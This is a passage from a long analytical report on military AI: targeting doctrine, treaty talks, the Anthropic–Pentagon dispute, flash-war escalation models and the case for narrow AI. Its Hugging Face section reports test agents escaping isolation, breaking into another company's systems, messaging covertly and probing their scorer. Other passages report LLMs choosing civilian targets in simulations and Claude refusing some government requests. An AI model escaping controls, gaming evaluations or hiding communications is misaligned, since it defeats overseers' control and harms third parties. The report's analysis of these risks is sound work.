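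The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the official was describing present practice, while the doctrine allows for a future in which the armed forces no longer require human approval.

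### Geneva, New York and the Red Cross

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. In 2019 they endorsed non-binding principles, including that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained".

The parties came closer to a treaty text on 4 September 2026, when their expert group adopted a report with elements for a possible instrument. According to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*, the states also agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, long one of their main disputes. The group's report left open whether the instrument would be binding. Campaigners wanted the review conference in November to start a year of negotiations on a binding protocol.

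The conference ended early on 21 November without doing so. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to continue their work for another two years. According to LB.ua, they did not commit to making the resulting rules binding. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 parties must consent, so a large majority was not enough. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure.

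Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, even though some of its drones can select targets. This suggests that an army under pressure will not always oppose new limits, but Ukraine has not had to apply such a protocol in combat.

The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, called the agreement an important achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new law called it disappointing but said it could have been much worse. Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention, where no single state could block a text. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States and Russia never joined that treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

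The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. It adopted a second a year later by 166 to 3, which led to consultations in New York. Another resolution of December 2024 concerns military AI more broadly, so it can also cover decision support. These resolutions put the subject on the agenda and express political support, but they do not bind states.

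The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made the most specific proposal, in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present. It also asks for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". The requirement for timely intervention and deactivation is stricter than "appropriate levels", because a drone that has lost its radio link clearly fails to meet it. The proposal would not apply to Lavender, because Lavender does not carry out attacks itself.

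The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general, including decision support. The United States launched it, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It calls for military AI to be used "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Endorsing states accept that they should test these systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones and train users to reduce automation bias. Of these texts, the declaration comes closest to addressing the problems in Gaza and at Minab, but it is voluntary and provides for no inspectors or penalties.

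### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March.

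Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its public views. The Pentagon argued that a commander must be able to count on software for any lawful mission. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, cites court records of Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted descriptions of violence. These refusals went beyond the two disputed uses, so they give the Pentagon's worry about reliability some independent support.

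Anthropic and the government have each won in court over the company's designation as a supply chain risk, under different statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk mainly as the risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage.

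On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. It applied a broader statute, which covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

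The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work, but does not exclude the company from the rest of the government. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons later, and that the ruling would discourage developers from adding safeguards. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later it was still undecided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

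Both sides have a point about who should set the limits. Voters can replace a government but not a company's management, which favours the Pentagon. But the Pentagon could have declined to buy Claude without blacklisting its maker, and Palantir says it replaced the model without disrupting operations.

The June memorandum extends the Pentagon's position to other suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, but allows waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The order covers only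 repeated violations, so a single negotiated restriction might still be allowed.

Even Anthropic's restrictions drew the usual line, in that they prohibited the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons but not in targeting support. Pentagon staff reportedly used Claude in operations against Iran. A court victory for Anthropic would therefore not remove language models from Maven.

### What each measure limits

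Measures can restrict the operator, the speed of decisions, the scale of attacks or the machine. The table shows which are binding and what evidence there is that they reduce harm.

| Limit on | Measure | Binding? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Commanders' responsibility for unlawful attacks | Yes, under the law of war | No comparison with and without enforcement |
| Operator | Training in the system's weaknesses | Within the Pentagon for weapons; voluntary in the Political Declaration | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but selection may explain it |
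| Speed | Minimum review time per target | No general rule | None |
| Scale | Limits on area and duration | Within the Pentagon for autonomous weapons; proposed by the ICRC | No public results |
| Scale | Caps on strikes or expected civilian deaths | Only if commanders order them | Casualty records offer weak support |
| Machine | Testing and legal review | Yes for weapons in many states; disputed for decision support | Results mostly secret |

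Responsibility is the broadest of these limits, and the June memorandum also holds commanders accountable for how they use AI. But accountability deters carelessness only if someone investigates. *Warfare* describes a further problem, that an autonomous weapon has no criminal intent and its user may not have foreseen what it would do. It suggests that the person who chose to activate the weapon may still be a suitable person to hold responsible. That is convincing if the weapon behaved as its tests predicted, but less so if it failed in a way nobody had warned the user about.

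A minimum review time would also limit how quickly an army could approve targets. At ten minutes per name, ten officers would need about 77 days to check Lavender's longest list, instead of less than three. An army could get around this by assigning 100 officers, who would finish in eight days. The rule would need an exception for urgent defence.

Limiting the area and duration of a weapon's search can reduce mistakes without a better classifier. Suppose two civilian lorries an hour cross each square kilometre of a region, and a weapon mistakes 1 per cent of them for launchers. If it searches 50 square kilometres for two hours, it meets 200 lorries and misidentifies two on average. If it searches five square kilometres for 15 minutes, it meets an average of 2.5 lorries and makes about one mistake in 40 missions. Directive 3000.09 sets this kind of limit by requiring an autonomous weapon to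 complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Maven has no comparable limit on the number of targets it may propose.

The evidence for caps comes from campaigns in which governments changed the rules on strikes. It concerns actual deaths, and most of the other measures have no evidence of that kind. In Somalia, however, Maven arrived soon after the rules changed, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the new rules.

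Testing has the most detailed rules, but outsiders can't tell what it prevents. States that belong to Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes targeting software. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't count how many weapons the process has stopped or improved. A statute, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, now requires notification when the Pentagon waives the directive, which helps oversight, although a waiver shows only that a review did not take place.

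The Pentagon has also begun to speed up such reviews for counter-drone weapons. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a new memorandum requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and generally to finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. They may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Avoiding duplicate tests makes sense when the equipment and its use are the same. But the rules make it easier to approve a request than to refuse it, because an official who refuses must give written reasons and the announcement mentions no such duty for one who approves.

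### What the public accepts

Public opinion follows roughly the same boundary as the law. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three did not involve lethal force: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and disrupting enemy communications with drones. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat and destroying enemy units with a defence system that acts without human intervention.

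In every country, people on average preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the automatic defence system lowest. But its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. People therefore had reservations about autonomous killing, but in most of these countries they did not reject it on average. The question may have made autonomous killing sound more acceptable by describing a defensive system, and an autonomous weapon sent to hunt people in a city might have scored lower.

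People who thought AI benefits society were much more supportive of its military uses, and people more willing to use military force were somewhat more supportive. Moral opposition to autonomous killing had almost no association with overall support for the six uses. It did help predict support for the automatic defence system, but the belief that AI is beneficial was about four times as strong a predictor. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, contrary to what the researchers expected. They suggest that some respondents may fear falling behind a rival that has a powerful technology.

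The survey is weaker evidence that people would accept Lavender or Maven as armies have used them. Its question on air strikes was only whether AI should identify potential targets, and included no error rate, review time or expected number of civilian deaths. Respondents answered in January 2026, before the strike on the school in Minab. The survey also did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where many people have direct experience of a war in which armies use these systems.

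## Theory and wargames on escalation at machine speed

Rules that rely on human judgement only work if a person has time to use it. In a "flash war", two automated forces would react to each other faster than their commanders could intervene, so a small error could grow into a battle that nobody ordered. No such war is known to have happened. The evidence is an analogy with a stock market crash, some theory, a few wargames and some real drone shootdowns.

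Suppose two rival navies keep armed, uncrewed boats in the same strait. One boat's software misclassifies a rival boat's sharp turn as the start of an attack, and the boat fires. Both navies' boats are programmed to return fire, so each side's shots trigger more from the other. By the time an officer ashore has read the first alert, forty boats are fighting. Apart from the first error, all the software has worked as designed. Faster targeting by one army, as with Maven, doesn't create this loop by itself, because the opponent's reactions must also be automatic.

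### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 per cent from the previous day's close, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. American regulators found that an investment company had set a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. The exchange's computers then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

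The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania sees striking parallels between the crash and interactions among military AI systems. It suggests that armed forces learn from the "circuit breakers" that markets introduced afterward, which halt trading in a single stock when its price moves too sharply. But Paul Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such safeguard.

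An exchange has the authority to stop all its traders at once, but nobody has that authority over two rival militaries. A navy could program its boats to cease fire after the first exchange of fire until an officer approves more, but if the enemy's boats kept firing, it would lose the boats that had stopped. Both navies might want to pause together, yet neither might dare to pause first. The exchanges also cancelled some of the day's most absurd trades, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

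In another respect, the analogy overstates how easily a flash war could happen. Trading programs act within milliseconds, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, and a cruise missile at 900 kilometres per hour needs 20 minutes to cover 300. Commanders could use that time to stop further launches if they understood what was happening. Weapons also run out of fuel and ammunition. For this reason, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) compares a single weapon that has escaped control to an industrial accident. A flash war is therefore most plausible where opposing forces are already close together, as in the strait, or in cyberspace, where an attack needs no flight time.

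### Fear of a faster enemy

Speed can also start a war without any technical error, by making it more dangerous to wait. During the Cold War, analysts called a weapon destabilising if it gave governments a reason to attack quickly in a crisis, before they had reliable information. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect autonomous weapons to be destabilising in this sense because their main advantage over remotely controlled ones is that they don't have to wait for an operator.

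A simple game shows how the incentive works. States A and B are in a crisis, and each must decide whether to wait or strike. The numbers are invented and measure each state's losses, with A's first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
| **A strikes** | −20, −100 | −60, −60 |

Both states do best if both wait. But if A expects B to strike, A loses less by striking too (60 instead of 100). A's choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to a strike by B. Striking is the better choice when

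p > a / (a + b)

where *a* is what A loses by attacking a state that would have waited (20), and *b* is what A saves by striking when B also strikes (40). The threshold is 20/60, or 33 per cent.

If both states buy faster automated forces, each can destroy more before the other responds. A state that strikes while the other waits now loses only 10, and a state that waits while the other strikes loses 140. The threshold falls to 10/90, or 11 per cent. A government that puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent would have waited before but would now strike, although it is no more aggressive or suspicious. Its rival can do the same calculation, so each side has a reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

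The game leaves out much of what governments can do in a crisis, such as moving ships out of range, putting forces on alert or telephoning each other. A leader may also refuse to start a war on an 11 per cent suspicion, even if striking first has the higher expected payoff. The result also depends on first strikes being effective. If both sides have spread their forces widely, *b* is small and speed matters less.

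Each side's beliefs about the other's software can matter as much as what the software does. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, makes this point and argues that AI alone is unlikely to transform the strategic balance. It predicts that AI will add to the effects of other advanced weapons by leaving less time for decisions.

The same fear affects what armies buy in peacetime. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber warfare. According to Altmann and Sauer, he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

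### How rare errors add up

The second route to a flash war needs no fear of a first strike, only many encounters. If the chance of a serious error in one encounter is *e*, and encounters are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* encounters is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If the software has a one in 1,000 chance of making an error in each encounter, the chance of at least one error is 63 per cent over 1,000 encounters and more than 99 per cent over 5,000. If the software were ten times as reliable, the chance over 1,000 encounters would be just under 10 per cent. The Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. At that rate, the chance over 1,000 encounters would be about 5 per cent, though a sortie by a friendly aircraft is much less tense than a meeting between rival boats.

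Most errors would not start a war. If one in 50 led to serious fighting, the chance of fighting over 1,000 encounters would be about 2 per cent at the original error rate. In the past, people have often kept errors from escalating by holding fire or accepting an apology. If automatic return of fire raised the share of errors that led to fighting from one in 50 to one in five, the chance would rise to 18 per cent at the same error rate. Fear of a faster enemy could also raise that share, since a government with a threshold of 11 per cent is more likely to treat a stray shot as the start of an attack.

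The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because boats with the same software share its faults. Suppose that low sunlight on the water causes errors on only one day in 1,000, but on every boat that day. If each of 1,000 boats has one encounter a day, the chance of any error on a given day is 0.1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if errors were independent. But when errors do occur, all 1,000 boats make them together, and the enemy will find that much harder to dismiss as an accident.

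### What happened in the wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the American research institute RAND, describes the best-known wargame on the subject. It was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy during the conflict to show how determined they were. According to RAND, the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation.

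Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had speculated that robots might destroy only one another and nobody would care. In the game, the conflict instead grew until people died, and "it was a different game after that". She says the machines escalated in ways the players didn't expect and couldn't manage.

One result is that governments may use autonomy as a signal, which creates a risk that the equations leave out. A government might switch its drones to automatic fire to look resolute, in the hope that the enemy will back down, but the switch would also remove the people who could stop an accidental exchange. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

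One game can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is. RAND's account doesn't describe a matching game with slower, crewed forces, so the same players might have escalated without any autonomous systems. The machines were also fictional, so the designers' rules or an umpire had to determine how they behaved. If those rules made the machines quick to shoot, the game would produce fast escalation whether or not real software would.

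Players in a later game considered what governments could do about the danger. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution set the game in the South China Sea six years in the future, with large uncrewed fleets on both sides and an American carrier group supporting the Philippines. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that the players concluded the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed craft even if China refused to. Existing rules are poorly suited to such craft. For example, some require lookouts, which a vessel without a crew can't have.

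Tom Shugart, who convened the game, argues that the United States would give up little, since it would probably program its craft to behave safely anyway, and that predictable behaviour by even one side reduces accidents. This is convincing for collisions and close passes, where it lowers *e* in the formula for half of the boats. It is less convincing for a rule to hold fire, because the side that follows the rule could lose some of its boats.

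Newer exercises involve more general AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as senior American officials responding to a "robot insurgency". The series concerns the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so it is poor evidence about boats and missiles that each do one job.

The same caution applies to crisis simulations in which language models make the decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reports 90 simulations with three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three chose some civilian targets, and a score for the civilian casualties they would accept rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models differed widely, with LLaMA choosing an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. These were general-purpose models, not adapted for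 military use, and they chose a country's moves from written descriptions. The results are a reason to test any model that proposes military plans, but they are little evidence of how a drone's tracking software would react to another drone. Newer models may also behave differently.

### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

The strongest experimental evidence against easy escalation concerns how people respond when an enemy shoots down a drone. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven short games with 28 players who had military experience. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three lost a crewed aircraft and its crew of four. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

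All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four teams that had lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. Some of their players joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". The teams that had lost a crew talked about recovering the bodies, and two planned to send forces into Katunia to do so.

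Seven games is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whether they lost a drone or a crewed aircraft, the chance of all three being in the crewed group was one in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

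Two real cases fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. Players in RAND's game also found that the conflict changed when people began to die.

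But these results only partly answer the flash war argument. Lin-Greenberg's human players had half an hour to talk, and the drone was remotely piloted. The restraint came from human judgement, which automatic return of fire removes. His evidence applies to a clash that stops long enough for commanders to assess the losses. If the boats in the strait destroyed only one another, both governments might then be glad to avoid further fighting.

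Restraint after each incident can also encourage more incidents. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone. The total risk depends on how often incidents happen and how likely each one is to escalate. Ten incidents with crewed aircraft, each with a 10 per cent chance of escalating, would produce one escalation on average. Forty drone incidents at 3 per cent each would produce 1.2, so the greater number of incidents would slightly outweigh the restraint. Nobody has measured these rates for real crises.

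### Automated defence

A fast machine can also give people more time. A captain who trusts the ship's automatic guns to stop a missile at the last moment can let an unidentified aircraft come closer before deciding whether to fire at it. Suppose that, in the game with faster forces, such defences cut the loss from waiting while the other side strikes, from 140 to 70, and change nothing else. Then *b* falls from 80 to 10, and the threshold for striking rises from 11 to 50 per cent.

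However, the same defences can protect an attacker from retaliation. If they also reduce the attacker's loss from 10 to 2 when it strikes a state that waits, the threshold falls back to 17 per cent. Altmann and Sauer count missile defence among the developments that threatened stability in the Cold War, and write that scares about accidental nuclear war influenced the decisions to limit such defences. Short-range guns on a ship are less of a problem because they protect only the ship, not a whole country that is attacking another. They can still fire at the wrong aircraft, so they give more time only to crews who have good reason to trust them.

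### Nuclear warning and command

A fast conventional war could become nuclear if a government feared losing its leaders or its nuclear forces before it could decide anything. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains that this fear could push states towards launch on warning (firing before the enemy's warheads arrive) or towards giving local commanders advance permission to launch. The danger is greater where the same command network serves both conventional and nuclear forces, because an attack on one may look like an attack on the other.

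Early warning is the most obvious use for AI, and its main problem is false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. The system used no machine learning. One that did would have a further weakness because, with no records of real nuclear missile attacks, developers would have to train it on simulated ones.

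The low base rate of real attacks is an even greater problem here than in target recognition. If a surprise attack came on one day in a million and a false alarm on one day in 10,000, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. An officer who had seen the software work correctly for ten years might still believe the first alarm. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND similarly worried that commanders might order strikes on the advice of AI assistants using wrong information.

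Faster detection could also give people in Petrov's position more time to decide. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and staff need eight of them to confirm the launch, leaders have 12 minutes to decide. Software that cuts confirmation to two minutes would give them 18. Horowitz makes this argument and adds that armed forces have strong reasons to keep control of their most destructive weapons. In 2022 the United States declared that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over such weapons.

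This caution has exceptions. In most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Russia has also announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, although experts disagree about how close it is to deployment.

Even with no role in launching weapons, AI could do harm by helping a state find its adversary's nuclear weapons. A state is less tempted to fire first if it is confident in its second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That ability depends largely on submarines and mobile launchers that an enemy can't find. Drones and recognition software might make them easier to track. But Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to locate all the launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Tracking submarines continuously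 would not be easy either, because small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly.

Horowitz expects the more confident states to keep AI out of dangerous nuclear roles, and suggests that vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new system more than it deserves. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. With experience, trust should come to match performance. Johnson, of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, is more pessimistic and argues that replacing human empathy and intuition with software in strategic decisions will be fundamentally destabilising.

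Horowitz concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle such disagreements. Users of nuclear systems may also never gain the experience that his last stage requires, because a warning system can run for decades without facing a real attack. A state's confidence in its second strike depends partly on what its rivals buy. If one state's navy gets better at tracking enemy submarines, the other side may move towards faster, more automatic launch procedures, even if the first state keeps its own nuclear weapons entirely under human control.

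## Whether keeping military AI narrow lowers the risk of catastrophe

AI doesn't need goals of its own to help start a war. Software that only tracks boats and returns fire could accidentally start a battle between two rival navies. Many researchers who study AI catastrophe still worry most about systems that do have their own goals, and some consider narrow systems safer. If they are right, a military could avoid the gravest danger by building its systems only from detectors, trackers and optimisers, without general-purpose agents.

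Writers disagree about how large a catastrophe has to be. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. Dubber and Lazar use a lower threshold, placing the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, near the bottom of the scale. A very large drone attack could reach the lower threshold, but reaching the higher one would take something like a nuclear war, a lasting tyranny over several large countries, or a loss of control over very capable AI.

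### The argument, premise by premise

The case for narrowness rests on four claims:

1. The worst AI risks come from capable systems that pursue goals nobody intended.
2. A narrow component has no such goals.
3. Joining narrow components doesn't create them.
4. Armies can keep their AI narrow for as long as the danger lasts.

If all four claims are true, an army that uses only narrow AI avoids the worst AI risks. The claims about joining components and about staying narrow are the hardest to defend, and people who make the argument often leave them out.

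Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the best support for the claim about goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals would give a capable system reasons to preserve itself, improve its abilities and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. The only goal of Google's translation program, for example, is to translate the sentence it is given. Acquiring more computers or avoiding being switched off next week would not help with that, however intelligent the program became. Drexler thinks almost all practical tasks have similar limits, and that developers can train systems not to waste effort outside them.

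In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks people can fairly easily control a system that is strong in only one of these. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three and to encourage what he calls Tool AI instead.

Neither of them wrote mainly about weapons, and neither claims that narrow systems are harmless. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger and notes that the chainsaw, though a tool, can still cut off a leg. He expects systems that combine two of the properties to take major effort to manage. A drone that flies better than any pilot and picks its own targets has both autonomy and a kind of intelligence. He would also regulate an expert virology program more strictly, even if it were narrow and passive, because of what people could do with it, and the same reasoning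 applies to a program that finds people to kill.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Keeping AI narrow can prevent incidents like one in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents worked together on a secret messaging board.

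Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) describes them as looking for answers that would let them pass a test called ExploitGym, without malicious intent. OpenAI asked the research organisation METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. On either account, they attacked another company's computers as a means of dealing with the test.

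A vehicle detector could not have done this. In the same environment, it would have returned bounding boxes and labels. It cannot open a network connection or send a message to another detector, and nothing in its training would lead it to reason about its scorer.

The incident also exposes a weakness in Drexler's reasoning. The models had a bounded task, solving an evaluation, but this did not limit the steps they took to complete it. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had anticipated this problem in a remark Drexler mentions, that a machine told to play the best possible game of chess might convert every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler answers that developers can train systems to suppress off-task actions, but OpenAI evidently had not succeeded in doing so.

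The vehicle detector is therefore safe in this respect more because its range of possible outputs is small than because its job is modest. An army that uses a program able only to keep a target list tidy is much better protected than one that gives a general agent the same job and tells it to do nothing else.

### Failures that stay within the task

Defenders of narrow systems also argue that when one fails, the failure stays within its task and operators can stop it. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado did not conceal its error or prevent operators from switching it off. A physical weapon that escapes control also runs out of fuel and ammunition.

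The supervisors of a detector mostly have to watch its error rate, but those of a general agent have to watch for kinds of misconduct they may never have imagined. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion had emerged more than two months earlier, and that the company considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

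But staying within a task is only reassuring if the task is small. Lavender stayed within its task when it marked 37,000 people. Stopping a system also takes time, a working link and someone who notices the fault. A drone that has lost its radio link keeps flying toward whatever it has locked onto. The analyst saw the changes at the school in Minab years before the strike but did not get the database corrected.

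Software that spreads by itself is the clearest exception. Dubber and Lazar cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms that spread around the world in 2017. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt, yet they caused more than $14 billion in damage. They had no goals in any meaningful sense. They copied themselves and disabled computers, as their makers had programmed them to, and needed no fuel to keep going. The damage was far below either threshold for a catastrophe, but an attack on water and power systems could cause much more.

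### When narrow parts are joined

Both Drexler and Aguirre recommend joining limited parts into larger systems. In Aguirre's version, the whole system is general and highly capable, but no component comes close to general intelligence, and people can follow what passes between the components. Drexler adds that collusion is less likely to succeed among more numerous and varied systems. This is mildly reassuring about strike systems, whose parts often come from many suppliers.

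However, components can produce a harmful pattern without colluding. Suppose an army flies 100 surveillance missions a day over two valleys with equal numbers of enemy fighters, and happens to send 60 to the eastern valley and 40 to the western one. The detector finds more fighters in the east because more drones are looking there. A scheduling program, built to put drones where they are most productive, moves ten flights a day to whichever valley had more detections. After four days no drone flies over the western valley, so it appears empty and the strikes concentrate on the east. The detector and the scheduler have both worked as designed, but together they have ended surveillance of the western valley, which neither was designed to do.

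Drexler calls tendencies of this kind tropisms, by analogy with a plant that grows towards light. He warns against mistaking them for the will of an agent, but he also writes that services joined together might develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, and that avoiding it needs further study. He offers no test an army could use to tell when a collection of parts has begun to behave like an agent, which is a serious gap in the argument for narrowness. Testing every combination also soon becomes impractical, because ten components can interact in 45 pairs and 50 components in 1,225, not counting larger groups.

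The scheduling error is far from a catastrophe, and an officer who looked at a map of the flights could correct it. The danger is greater when one of the connected components can make plans.

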